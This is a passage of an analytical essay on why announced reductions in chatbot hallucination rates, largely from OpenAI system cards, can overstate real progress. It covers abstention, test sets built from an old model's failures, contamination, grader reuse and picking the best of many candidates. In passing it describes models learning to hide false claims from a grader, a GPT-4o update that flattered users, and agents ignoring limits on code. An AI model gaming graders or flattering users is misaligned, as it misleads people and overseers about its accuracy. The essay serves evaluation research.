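| Declines only questions it would get wrong | 60 | 20 | 20 | 25% |

OpenAI recommends scoring tests in a way that penalizes confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty. For example, a right answer might earn one point, an abstention might earn none, and a wrong answer might lose points. The model that declines only the questions it would get wrong scores higher than the old model with any penalty. The model that declines at random scores higher only if the penalty is more than 1.5 points. But with a penalty that high, the old model's total score is negative, and users would do better not to ask either model.

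By this measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini clearly improved on o4-mini in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison. Its share of right answers was only two percentage points lower, while its share of wrong answers was 49 points lower. It therefore scores higher as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a twenty-fifth of the credit for a right one. It must have been quite good at choosing which questions to decline. On the questions each model attempted, the error rate fell from 76% to 54%, a reduction of 29%, compared with 65% across all questions.

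Other figures in the GPT-5 card show that an error rate can be misleading when reported without the share of right answers. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest model in the table, was wrong on 31% of questions, and the much larger gpt-5-thinking was wrong on 40%. But the small model was right on only 11% and declined the other 58%, while the large one was right on 55%. Wrong answers fell by six percentage points from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, and five of those points were also due to abstention.

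Conversations are harder to score this way than short questions, because a model can answer one part of a request and decline another, or write that Kilimanjaro is "probably" in Kenya. A developer has to decide whether a hedged falsehood counts as an error, and should apply the same rule to both models. To show that a reduction didn't come from the new model saying less, the developer could publish the number of true claims per answer, the share of requests that the model declined in whole or in part, and how often the answers gave users what they asked for. OpenAI published the number of true claims per answer for GPT-5, and the SimpleQA results include the share of requests declined.

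### Errors outside the test set

Halving the errors in flagged conversations does not halve all the errors users encounter. Suppose the kinds of cases users flag account for 200 of every 1,000 errors in production traffic. If a new model makes half as many of those errors and the same number of others, the total falls from 1,000 to 900. The overall reduction is 10%, which is the 50% reduction multiplied by the 20% share.

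The other 800 errors affect the total more than the 200 do. If they fell by a tenth, the overall reduction would be 18%. If they rose by an eighth, the total would not change.

A developer that reduces errors in flagged conversations will probably reduce them in others too, since better use of sources, for instance, should help with most factual questions. But tests on different conversations can give conflicting results. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports an improvement on flagged conversations, but a separate check for deceptive behaviour on representative ChatGPT prompts suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

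OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal details had caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other, and planned to investigate. This is plausible because a grader may mistake a detail for a fabrication if the text that supported it has been removed. Fabricating facts is also a narrower category than making factual errors. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.5 got worse, but it is a reason not to assume that progress on flagged conversations extends to everything else.

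To estimate the overall effect, a developer needs to know what share of the errors in ordinary conversations resemble the flagged ones. Measuring this again requires a random sample of ordinary conversations. If the developer doesn't know that share, the 50% reduction is compatible with almost any change in the total number of errors.

### Combining figures from several releases

A series of announced reductions can be combined only if each release was compared with the one before it on similar prompts. In that case, if one release halves errors and the next halves them again, a quarter remain. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%* reports that figure for high-stakes questions when the model could search the web. OpenAI later announced reductions on high-stakes prompts of 52.5% for GPT-5.5 Instant and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Multiplying what remains after each step (0.732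 × 0.475 × 0.32) leaves 11%, so errors would have fallen by 89% over the three releases if the comparisons met that condition.

But this mixes claim-level and response-level reductions. The models at each step may also not match, because OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in June, between its last two announcements.

Multiplying successive reductions can also give the wrong total when every individual figure is correct. Suppose model A is wrong on 40% of history questions and 40% of news questions. Model B is wrong on 20% of history questions and still 40% of news questions. The developer tests on history and reports that errors fell by half. The developer then rebuilds the test set from recent flags, which mostly concern news. Model C is wrong on 20% of news questions and still 20% of history questions, so the developer again reports that errors fell by half. Multiplying the two results gives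 a 75% reduction from A to C, but on an even mix of history and news questions, errors fell from 40% to 20%, a reduction of 50%.

Changes to how a developer runs and grades a test can do even more damage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, gives GPT-5.4 a HealthBench score 0.8 points below GPT-5.2's. In the GPT-5.5 card seven weeks later, OpenAI used an updated version of the test and recomputed the older models' scores. Before the adjustment for length, the results were:

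| | March card | April card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 58.4 |

In the April card's direct comparison, GPT-5.5 scores 2.3 points lower than GPT-5.2. Adding the 0.8-point fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 in March to the 2.7-point rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 in April would instead put GPT-5.5 about two points higher. The grading may not be all that changed between March and April, since GPT-5.4's answers averaged 3,311 characters in March and 2,275 in April.

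OpenAI published all of these HealthBench scores, so anyone can spot the inconsistency. If a developer publishes only a percentage for each release, a similar change in a flagged-error test could go unnoticed. The developer can solve this problem by comparing the first and last models directly on the same version of the test, as OpenAI did here. This requires keeping old models working, but that costs little compared with training a new one.

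### Serious and trivial errors

The number of errors can also halve without any reduction in the most harmful ones. Suppose an old model makes 90 trivial errors and 10 serious ones, and a new model makes 40 trivial errors and 10 serious ones. If a trivial error does 1 unit of harm and a serious error does 50, total harm falls by only 8%, from 590 units to 540.

The opposite can also happen, and may have happened with GPT-5. gpt-5-main made 38% fewer false claims per response than GPT-4o, and OpenAI found that 44% fewer of its responses contained a major error. If major and minor errors had fallen by the same percentage, the share of responses with a major error would normally have fallen by no more than 38%. Major errors therefore probably fell by a larger percentage than minor ones, unless they became more concentrated in a few responses. The same reasoning applies to gpt-5-thinking, which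 made about 70% fewer false claims per response than o3 and had 78% fewer responses with a major error.

Testing high-stakes subjects separately helps, but the subject alone doesn't determine how serious an error is. A legal answer can give the wrong founding year for a law firm, which hardly matters, while a cooking answer can describe a poisonous mushroom as edible. To weight errors by severity, the grader has to judge the likely consequences of each false claim, and people may disagree about these more than about the facts.

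OpenAI already rates the severity of each case from 0 to 4 when it tests whether its coding agents act against users' wishes, for example by ignoring limits on which code they may change. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 behaved slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories, but nearly all of the cases were of low severity. Cases rated 3 made up 0.01% for both models, and none were rated 4. A count without severity ratings would have shown only that the newer model was worse. A similar scale for factual errors would show whether a halving included the errors that hurt people.

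### What a well-run halving establishes

Suppose a developer runs two models under the same conditions on one fixed set of flagged conversations, and an audited grader finds that the new model's claim-level error rate is half the old one's. Suppose also that the new model makes as many true claims per answer as the old one and declines to answer no more often, and that the set is large enough to rule out chance and doesn't consist mainly of the old model's mistakes.

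This would be good evidence that, in conversations like these, the new model's statements are false half as often and users get just as much information. Someone who asks similar questions and has to choose between the two models should choose the new one, even without knowing how common errors are in ordinary use. If major errors have also halved, the case for switching is stronger.

A relative reduction may also apply more widely than the error rates it is calculated from. If the extra difficulty of flagged conversations multiplies both models' claim-level error rates by the same factor, the relative reduction would be the same in ordinary use. With a factor of ten, for example, a fall from 20% to 10% on the test would correspond to a fall from 2% to 1% in ordinary use.

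In its August results, OpenAI found a reduction in errors of roughly 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol on each of three quite different prompt sets. A similar reduction in ordinary use is therefore a reasonable guess, although all three sets are difficult by design. GPT-5.6 Luna's reductions varied too much across the sets to support such a guess.

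## How selecting an old model's mistakes favours its successor

A test set built from one model's mistakes contains none of the prompts the model answered correctly. A new model scores well by avoiding the old mistakes, while any mistakes it makes on other prompts don't count. Two equally accurate models can therefore get very different scores.

Part of the gap comes from chance, because models answer the same prompt differently from one attempt to the next and the old model might not have repeated some of its recorded mistakes. The rest comes from the two models tending to make mistakes on different prompts. Running the old model again on the same prompts removes the first effect but not the second.

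*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) says that absolute scores on tests built from an old model's mistakes are meaningless as measures of what a model can do, but treats comparisons between models as a largely separate question.

### Mistakes that might not happen again

*Place Matters* (2025) put legal questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the models often gave different answers to the same question, so the researchers took ten answers each time.

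Suppose a model's chance of making an error varies across prompts according to a Beta(1,9) distribution, which has an average of 10%. The chance is below about 7% for half of the prompts and above 30% for 4% of them. The developer runs every prompt once and keeps the ones the model got wrong. Hard prompts are more likely to end up in this set, but it also contains many easier ones on which the model happened to make an error.

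After one observed error, a Beta(1,9) distribution becomes Beta(2,9), which has a mean of 2/11, or 18%. An identical model tested on the same set will therefore err on only 18% of it. Because the recorded answers were all wrong, the identical model will seem to have cut errors by 82%. This is regression to the mean, which occurs because an extreme result is usually partly luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next attempt.

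The effect is smaller for a model that fails consistently. If a model only ever failed the same tenth of prompts, a second run on those prompts would show no improvement. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave Llama 3, a small model from Meta, 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. It got 906 of them wrong every time, and those questions accounted for 72% of all its wrong answers. A second run on its recorded mistakes would therefore have corrected at most about 28% of them. Long answers to open questions probably vary more.

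Evaluators can correct for this by running the old model again on the same prompts and comparing its new answers with the new model's. In the Beta example, both models then err on 18% of the prompts, so the measured reduction is zero. OpenAI probably does this, since its cards take comparison figures from the latest versions of older models. Keeping only the prompts that the old model fails repeatedly would also reduce the effect of luck, but it would make the set even more specific to that model's weaknesses.

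### Two equally good models with different weak spots

Now remove luck entirely. Two models answer 10,000 prompts, and each always fails the same 1,000. They share 500 of those failures:

| Test set | Prompts | Old model's errors | New model's errors | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Tie |
| Old model's failures | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | New model makes 50% fewer |
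| New model's failures | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | Old model makes 50% fewer |
| Either model's failures | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Tie |

On prompts chosen because the old model failed them, the new model makes half as many errors as the old one, although it is no more accurate overall. Running the old model again does not change this result, because it fails every prompt again.

The test counts the 500 errors that the new model fixed and misses the 500 that it introduced:

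measured reduction = errors fixed ÷ old errors

true reduction = (errors fixed − errors introduced) ÷ old errors

A real improvement can also look larger than it is. Suppose the old model fails 1,000 prompts and the new model fails 800, including 500 that the old model also failed. The new model has fixed 500 errors and introduced 300. Testing it only on the old model's failures would show a 50% reduction in errors, but the true reduction is 20%. The two figures agree only if the new model introduces no errors.

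Luck and different weak spots can occur together. Suppose the new model's error chances also follow the Beta(1,9) distribution, but its error chance on a given prompt is unrelated to the old model's. On the old model's recorded failures, the new model errs 10% of the time, while the old model errs 18% of the time when run again. The new model still seems to make 45% fewer errors.

### The same effect in real models

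Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared three OpenAI models on 900 public test questions and published how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Their figures allow a rough reconstruction of what tests built from each model's failures would have shown for GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Subject | All questions | GPT-5.5's failures | GPT-5.6 Sol's failures |
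|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | Sol makes 4% fewer errors | Sol makes 16% fewer | GPT-5.5 makes 12% fewer |
| Olympiad mathematics | Sol makes 9% more | Sol makes 13% fewer | GPT-5.5 makes 20% fewer |
| Following instructions | Sol makes 11% more | Sol makes 24% fewer | GPT-5.5 makes 40% fewer |

In two of the three subjects, Sol did worse overall but would have looked better if the comparison had used only the questions GPT-5.5 failed. The last two columns use one answer per question from each model, so they reflect luck as well as real differences. The questions also differ from ChatGPT conversations. Sol's decline in following instructions came almost entirely from small departures from the required format.

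Luck doesn't explain all the new errors, though. Xu and Wu asked each model every question 50 times and counted a change as reliable if it was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points. Sol was reliably better than GPT-5.5 on 7.6% of the knowledge questions and reliably worse on 4.4%. When the researchers shuffled the two models' answers at random, they almost never found a reliable change.

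Cacioli found a similar pattern between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, after excluding questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Of 454 questions that Llama 3 had rarely or never answered correctly, Llama 3.1 was reliably better on 163 and reliably worse on none. Of 187 that Llama 3 had usually or always answered correctly, it was reliably worse on 105 and better on none. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Some of this pattern is inevitable, since a score near zero can hardly fall. But Llama 3.1 did worse than Llama 3 in physics and better in law, economics and psychology, which suggests that its weaknesses really had changed.

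The most direct evidence comes from research on adversarial filtering, which makes a test harder by removing questions that are easy for a chosen model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, did this with 18 models on four tests of language understanding. The filtered tests were harder for nearly all the models, but especially for the one used to filter them. Most models fell several places in the ranking on tests filtered with their own base model, and none rose.

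Phang and colleagues also examined a test whose questions people had written to make a particular model, RoBERTa-Large, answer wrongly. On two of its three parts, most models scored about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa-Large scored markedly worse. Phang and colleagues had trained their version of RoBERTa-Large separately from the one the question writers used, but from the same base model, so the disadvantage extends to closely related models.

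### When models share most of their errors

The bias shrinks if the new model fails mostly where the old one did. With 900 shared failures instead of 500, an equally good new model would make only 10% fewer errors than the old one on the conversations the old one failed. Models learn from similar data, so a large overlap is plausible, particularly between models from the same company.

Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, had people check 17 models' answers to 827 Arabic questions. Claude Opus 4 gave false answers to 273 of them, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 296. Both models failed on about 217 questions, which is 61.6% of those that at least one of them failed on. Sonnet 4.5 would therefore seem to make 21% fewer errors than Opus 4 in a test using only the questions Opus 4 failed on, although it made 8% more overall. Opus 4 would seem to make 27% fewer errors than Sonnet 4.5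 in a test using only the questions Sonnet 4.5 failed on.

The overlap was somewhat higher between pairs of DeepSeek models (65.8%) and between pairs of Qwen models (69.8%). All these figures may be higher than a typical set of questions would give, because Alansari and Luqman selected 327 of the questions by keeping only those that at least three models had failed. This excluded errors that only one or two models made.

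The overlap between GPT-5's false answers and those of the other models was much lower, often below 35%. This is partly because the models gave different numbers of false answers. GPT-5 gave 208, and Noon, the weakest model, gave 703. Even if Noon had failed every question that GPT-5 failed, the overlap would have been only 30%.

More accurate models seem to make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 71 and 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guesses. On the larger one, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Agreement was higher between more accurate models and between models from the same company.

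However, two models can usually give the same wrong answer when both are wrong and still fail on different questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model missed 9.5% of the questions, and for about five-sixths of those, at least one other model was right.

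The evidence suggests that selection alone can make a new model from the same company look roughly 10% to 25% better. That is too little to explain a halving of errors, but enough to create the appearance of a small improvement or hide a small decline.

### How much this affects OpenAI's results

OpenAI's flagged conversations come from users of "prior models". The bias depends on how many of the flags come from the model that the new one is compared with. Suppose two equally good models each fail half of the prompts that an unrelated older model failed, and the new model also fails half of the comparison model's failures. In a set of 1,000 prompts:

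| Flags from the comparison model | Comparison model's errors | New model's errors | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 50% | 750 | 500 | 33% |
| 10% | 550 | 500 | 9% |
| None | 500 | 500 | 0% |

Excluding conversations in which users flagged the comparison model does not fully remove the bias if the remaining conversations come from a closely related model. If the comparison model fails on 80% of those prompts and the new model fails on 50%, the apparent reduction in failures is 38%.

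OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant. If the flagged conversations were recent, GPT-5.3 Instant may well have written many of the flagged responses, because it was ChatGPT's default model at the time. If OpenAI had stopped adding conversations to the set a year earlier, GPT-5.3 Instant wrote none of them. OpenAI could publish the share of flagged responses that came from each model without revealing any conversation.

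OpenAI's August results suggest that the bias was not large when GPT-5.5 Instant was the comparison model. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol each improved about as much on the flagged conversations as on the factuality-heavy prompts. If selection had greatly inflated the improvement on the flagged conversations, that improvement should have been the larger of the two. This reasoning fails if OpenAI also chose the factuality-heavy prompts because older models had struggled with them, which is possible because it designed all three sets to be difficult.

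Small differences, such as Sol's "slightly fewer" errors than GPT-5.5 in July, deserve more suspicion. If many of the flagged conversations were with GPT-5.5, Sol could get that result even if it were no more accurate overall, or slightly less accurate.

In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recognises this problem in another test, which used prompts that attacker models had written to get past earlier models' safeguards. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of these harmful requests than Astra did, and OpenAI called this "expected" because of how the prompts were made. In the card's section on flagged conversations, OpenAI doesn't warn that the comparison may favour the newer model.

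### Why the reproduction rate is most exposed

A model's answer adds to the reproduction rate only if it repeats the error flagged for the same prompt. The old model is more likely to do this because the flagged errors are its own. A new model can lower the rate by giving a different answer that is just as false.

Suppose the old model repeats all 1,000 of its flagged errors, while an equally good new model fails 500 of the prompts and repeats the old model's false statement in 300 of those. The response-level error rate is then 50% lower for the new model, and the reproduction rate is 70% lower. If only 125 of the new model's errors match the old model's, the reproduction rate is 88% lower.

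A low match is realistic for open questions because a model that writes freely can invent almost anything, whereas the models in the multiple-choice studies had only a few wrong options to choose from. For example, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) cites an earlier study of 16 models in which 81% of the distinct invented library names came from only one model each. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of code in the Rust programming language, found that models shared 55% of the modules they invented but only 25% of other invented items. The researchers suggest that gaps in training data lead different models to the same false module names, while the other errors depend more on context.

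Luck also affects the reproduction rate, because a model may give a different false answer on each attempt. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) examined prompts on which two models, LLaDA and Dream, had both given false answers, with three attempts from each. LLaDA mostly repeated one answer on 69.8% of the prompts, but Dream did so on only 19.1%. Retesting Dream on its own recorded errors could therefore produce a low reproduction rate, even if its new answers were just as false.

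Selection could therefore explain why Sol's reproduction rate improved more in July than its response-level error rate did. Deliberate repair of known errors could also explain it.

### Flags from several models

The simplest improvement is to collect flagged conversations from several models, preferably ones no more closely related to the comparison model than to the new one. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with a diverse group of models could reduce the harm to any one of them. A developer can also report results separately for each model's flagged conversations. If the new model improves by 40% on the comparison model's conversations but by 10% on the other models', the 10% is the better estimate of how much it has improved.

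Flags from the new model are the most valuable addition to the set, and a developer could collect some before launch by giving the model to a small share of users. The developer should take flags from the same number of conversations with each model, because otherwise most of the set will come from the old model, which has been in use for months. A prompt that both models fail has two chances of entering the set, so the developer should also count it half as much as the others.

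### The reverse test

After release, users will flag the new model's errors, and the developer can run the old model on those conversations. If the old model does about as well on them as the new model did on the conversations flagged for the old model's errors, most of the announced improvement came from selection.

The two tests together can also give an estimate of the true change:

new error rate ÷ old error rate = new model's error rate on the old model's failures ÷ old model's error rate on the new model's failures

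In the earlier example, the old model fails 1,000 prompts, the new one fails 800, and 500 of those failures are shared. The new model therefore fails 50% of the prompts the old model failed, while the old model fails 62.5% of the prompts the new model failed. Dividing 50 by 62.5 gives 0.8, the true ratio of the new model's failures to the old model's, which is a 20% reduction. The method works because both percentages are based on the same 500 shared failures. It also works when answers vary by chance, provided that each model writes fresh answers to the prompts the other failed.

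The estimate assumes that users ask both models similar questions and are equally likely to flag errors from either. If users trust the new model more and report fewer of its mistakes, the two sets of flags are no longer comparable. News questions are also a problem, since the old model may know less about events after its training.

A developer can't easily replace the reverse test by predicting where the new model will fail. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied six updates to open models and found that the old model's difficulty or low confidence did not fully explain the new errors. In one case, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

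The reverse test produces results only some weeks after launch, when most people have already read the announcement. But OpenAI revises its system cards after publication, as it did with GPT-6 Astra's health scores, and could add these results the same way.

### A random sample of ordinary conversations

A random sample of conversations avoids the problem because the developer chooses them without regard to whether either model made an error. It contains far fewer errors than a flagged set of the same size, so it works best alongside the flagged set.

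OpenAI already replays random samples of ordinary conversations. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way, it also had GPT-5.5 write new answers and compared them with GPT-5.5's original ones. The rates of disallowed content in the two sets of answers typically differed by a factor of about 1.2, and the rates of deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour by about 1.5. On a random sample, the two rates should roughly agree, so a large gap suggests a fault in the replay. A flagged set can't provide this check, because all the original answers were wrong.

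OpenAI has used these samples to look for particular kinds of bad behaviour, including fabricating facts, but has not used them to publish an overall factual error rate. It wrote that it did not consider the increases it found for Sol high-risk, because "the overall rate of fabricated facts is very low" and the grader for that category was less precise. This implies that Sol fabricated facts somewhat more often than GPT-5.5 in the random sample, although it made slightly fewer errors on the flagged conversations. The grader's imprecision may fully explain this disagreement, but the same disagreement would appear if a new model fixed old errors and introduced others.

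## When test conversations influence training or model choice

A new model can also score well on a flagged-error test because the test conversations influenced how it was trained, tuned or chosen. This is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone cheating. Developers collect users' complaints mainly to fix the underlying problems, so the same complaint can easily end up in both the training data and the test.

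OpenAI says it collected user-flagged conversations to make GPT-4 more factual, and its policy allows it to train on conversations that ChatGPT users rate. It is unknown whether OpenAI has trained any model on the conversations in its flagged-error test set. OpenAI doesn't mention keeping them out of training when it describes the set in its August and September 2026 cards.

### Repair and generalisation

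A repair test checks whether the developer has fixed known mistakes. Suppose ChatGPT told a user that it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin. The developer should correct this, and may train on that very conversation to do so. Running the conversation again shows whether the correction worked, and running it on later models shows whether it lasted. OpenAI runs this kind of test for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety rules. For GPT-6 Astra, it reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure the new model resists them.

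A generalisation test measures whether the model makes fewer mistakes that nobody has reported yet. The developer must not train on the test conversations, because a model can learn the answers to particular questions without becoming more accurate on others.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 flagged conversations, trains the new model on half of them and keeps the other half out. The response-level error rates might be:

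| | Old model | New model | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 conversations used in training | 60% | 15% | 75% |
| 500 conversations kept out | 60% | 48% | 20% |
| All 1,000 | 60% | 31.5% | 47.5% |

The developer can accurately report that it removed 75% of the errors in the conversations it set out to fix. But users should expect a 20% reduction in errors on new questions of this kind, so it would be misleading to present either 75% or 47.5% as the reduction for new questions.

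The reproduction rate counts only errors that the developer already knows about, so it measures how well the developer has fixed them. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly less likely to reproduce user-reported hallucinations" would be fair even if OpenAI had trained the model on every one of those hallucinations. Most readers will take "37.3% fewer inaccurate claims" to mean that the model makes fewer errors in new conversations too, which is a fair reading only if the test conversations stayed out of training.

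### Flagged conversations as training data

Test conversations influence training most directly when they become training data. A flagged-error test cuts the conversation before the faulty answer, but the original may also contain the user's correction. If a model is trained on the full conversation, its training data includes the test question followed shortly by a correction such as "No, Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania."

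Flagging a conversation can make it more likely to be used for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT users can opt out of training, but if they then give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company stores a rated conversation for up to five years and may use the feedback to train its models. These policies permit such training but don't show that either company trained on any particular conversation. OpenAI's August card lists information from users among its training data but doesn't mention flagged conversations.

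If a model had trained on the test conversations, it would do much better on them than on similar ones that the developer kept out of training. It might also be able to continue a test conversation word for word.

To keep test conversations out of the training data, it is safer to give each one an identification number when the flag arrives, and exclude it by that number, than to search for matching text. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) note in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that developers commonly remove training text that shares too many runs of words with a test. This works less well for flagged conversations, because the developer has removed personal details from the test copy and may have edited the training copy differently.

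A developer can keep every test conversation out of training and still train on thousands like them. In 2023, OpenAI reported doing something similar to reduce GPT-4's factual errors. It collected ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as "not factual", along with comparisons in which people had labelled some answers as better than others, and used the comparisons to train reward models. A reward model predicts which answers people would prefer, and the developer then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI also used flagged examples to test GPT-4, but doesn't say whether it kept them separate from those it collected for training.

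User feedback has entered training more directly since then. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, and OpenAI withdrew it within days, although tests before release had generally looked good. OpenAI thinks the ratings contributed, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

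*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training on data similar to a test can raise a model's score. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from 0 to 70% while keeping the total amount of training fixed. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site and had complained to its organisers, but they disclose this and the experiment doesn't depend on it.

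Training on real users' questions is a sensible way to improve a model. The ArenaHard gain may be real for people who ask Arena-style questions, but it would be wrong to expect the same gain elsewhere. In a flagged-error test, this kind of training would improve results more on flagged conversations than on other factual prompts. The August results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna show no such gap between the flagged and factuality-heavy sets, although OpenAI may have trained on conversations similar to both.

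Staff can also carry information from the test into training without copying any text. If they read the failures, notice many mistakes about tax and buy more tax data, the test has influenced the model. The developer can prevent this by letting staff read failures from one set of conversations and using a separate set for the published result.

### A grader used in both training and testing

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the same grader later scores the factuality test, the model may have learned to get high scores from that grader instead of being accurate. For example, the model might replace false claims that the grader can easily look up with false claims too obscure to check.

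Suppose 10% of each model's claims are false, and the grader never marks a true claim as false. It catches 80% of the old model's false claims, so the measured error rate is 8%. Training against this grader makes the new model's false claims harder to catch, and the grader catches only 40% of them. The measured rate falls to 4%, although the new model is no more accurate.

OpenAI has used models to judge factual accuracy for training. For GPT-4, it asked the model to list the false statements in its own answers and rewrite the answers without them. It repeated this up to five times if the check still found errors, then used the pairs of original and corrected answers to train a reward model. This method targeted errors about material the user had supplied, so it differs from checking facts on the web.

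In 2025, OpenAI also listed correctness among the things it considers when choosing reward signals. It has not disclosed whether any of those signals come from the grader used on the flagged conversations, or from a closely related one.

A developer can check whether the new model has learned the test grader's habits by having people or another company's model grade both models' answers again. It probably has if they find a much smaller reduction in errors than the original grader did. The best way to prevent this is to keep the test grader and its exact instructions out of training.

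Training a model against a flagged-error test that counts only errors would push it towards declining questions and leaving out useful facts. Most tests have the opposite effect. OpenAI's "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models learn to guess because most tests reward right answers and give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Even if no test material enters training, the developer may use the test to decide which model to release. Developers usually produce several candidates that differ in their training data or settings. If staff choose the candidate with the best score on the flagged set and then announce that score, it will usually overstate the model's accuracy, because the best score is likely to reflect luck as well as accuracy.

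Suppose a developer has 20 candidates, each with a true error rate of 30%, the same as the old model's. The test has a standard error of 3 points, which is the typical size of the chance difference between a measured rate and the true one. With 20 independent measurements, the lowest will on average be about 1.87 standard errors below the truth, or 5.6 points. The winner will therefore seem to have an error rate of 24.4%, and the developer could announce 19% fewer errors without having improved anything. The effect grows quickly at first and then slows down:

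| Equally good candidates | Average luck of the best one | Apparent reduction from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0% |
| 2 | 1.7 points | 6% |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 12% |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 15% |
| 20 | 5.6 points | 19% |
| 50 | 6.7 points | 22% |

These figures assume that each candidate's luck is independent. But all the candidates answer the same conversations, so an unusually easy set raises all their scores and the old model's. If half of the variance comes from this shared luck, the best of 20 candidates gains about 4 points over the old model by luck, instead of 5.6.

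Real candidates also differ in quality, which makes choosing among them worthwhile. Suppose their true error rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the same as the test's standard error. The best scorer among 20 candidates will then have a measured error rate about 8 points below the average. About half of that lead is due to luck, so the developer was right to choose this candidate but should expect its error rate to be about 4 points higher on new conversations than on the test.

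Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena in a single month before releasing Llama 4, and the site did not require it to publish all the scores. In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a company that chose to publish only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Two versions of a larger model, which the researchers had considered about equally good, scored 1,059 and 1,097.

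It is unclear whether OpenAI chooses models by their scores on flagged conversations. Its 2025 account describes testing many small training changes separately and combining them into one updated model. OpenAI had used hallucination tests mostly to track progress, but promised to start treating hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch. That should be good for users, and it also makes factuality scores more likely to influence which version they get.

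The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of one model. Reuel and Hardy, the Stanford researchers who criticised the GPT-6 Astra card, told Forlini that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get higher scores, which is known as "benchmaxxing". They did not establish that OpenAI had done this with GPT-6 Astra. An engineer at Snorkel AI, which works on AI evaluation, offered a more innocent explanation, saying that the model version and test settings often still change in the last days before a launch.

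To keep luck from inflating the score, the developer can choose a candidate using one set of conversations and then measure it once on another. Luck on the first set does not carry over to the second, so the second score is neither too high nor too low on average. A large drop from the first score to the second would show how much luck had contributed. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish the score of every version submitted and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. A developer with a private test could at least publish the number of candidates it tried.

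### Corrections that spread on the web

A flagged error can also disappear because the right answer has become easier to find. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong opening date for a new railway line. Users post the mistake online, and a newspaper prints the correct date. The next model learns the date from the article, even though the developer never trained it on the test conversation.

The new model is better on this question, so users benefit. But this is weak evidence of improvement on equally obscure facts that nobody has written about since. If corrections have spread for 100 of 1,000 flagged conversations and the error rate on those falls from 60% to 10%, the overall rate falls from 60% to 55%. This is a relative reduction of about 8%, with no change in the other 900 conversations.

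This is less of a problem if both models can search the web at the same time. Without search, only the more recent training data is likely to include the correction. A developer can report separate results for facts that were well documented before the old model's training ended. If the new model improves only on the other facts, more recent data is the likely reason. The developer should also check whether a model with search has found a web page that quotes the flagged conversation.

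### Evidence from public tests

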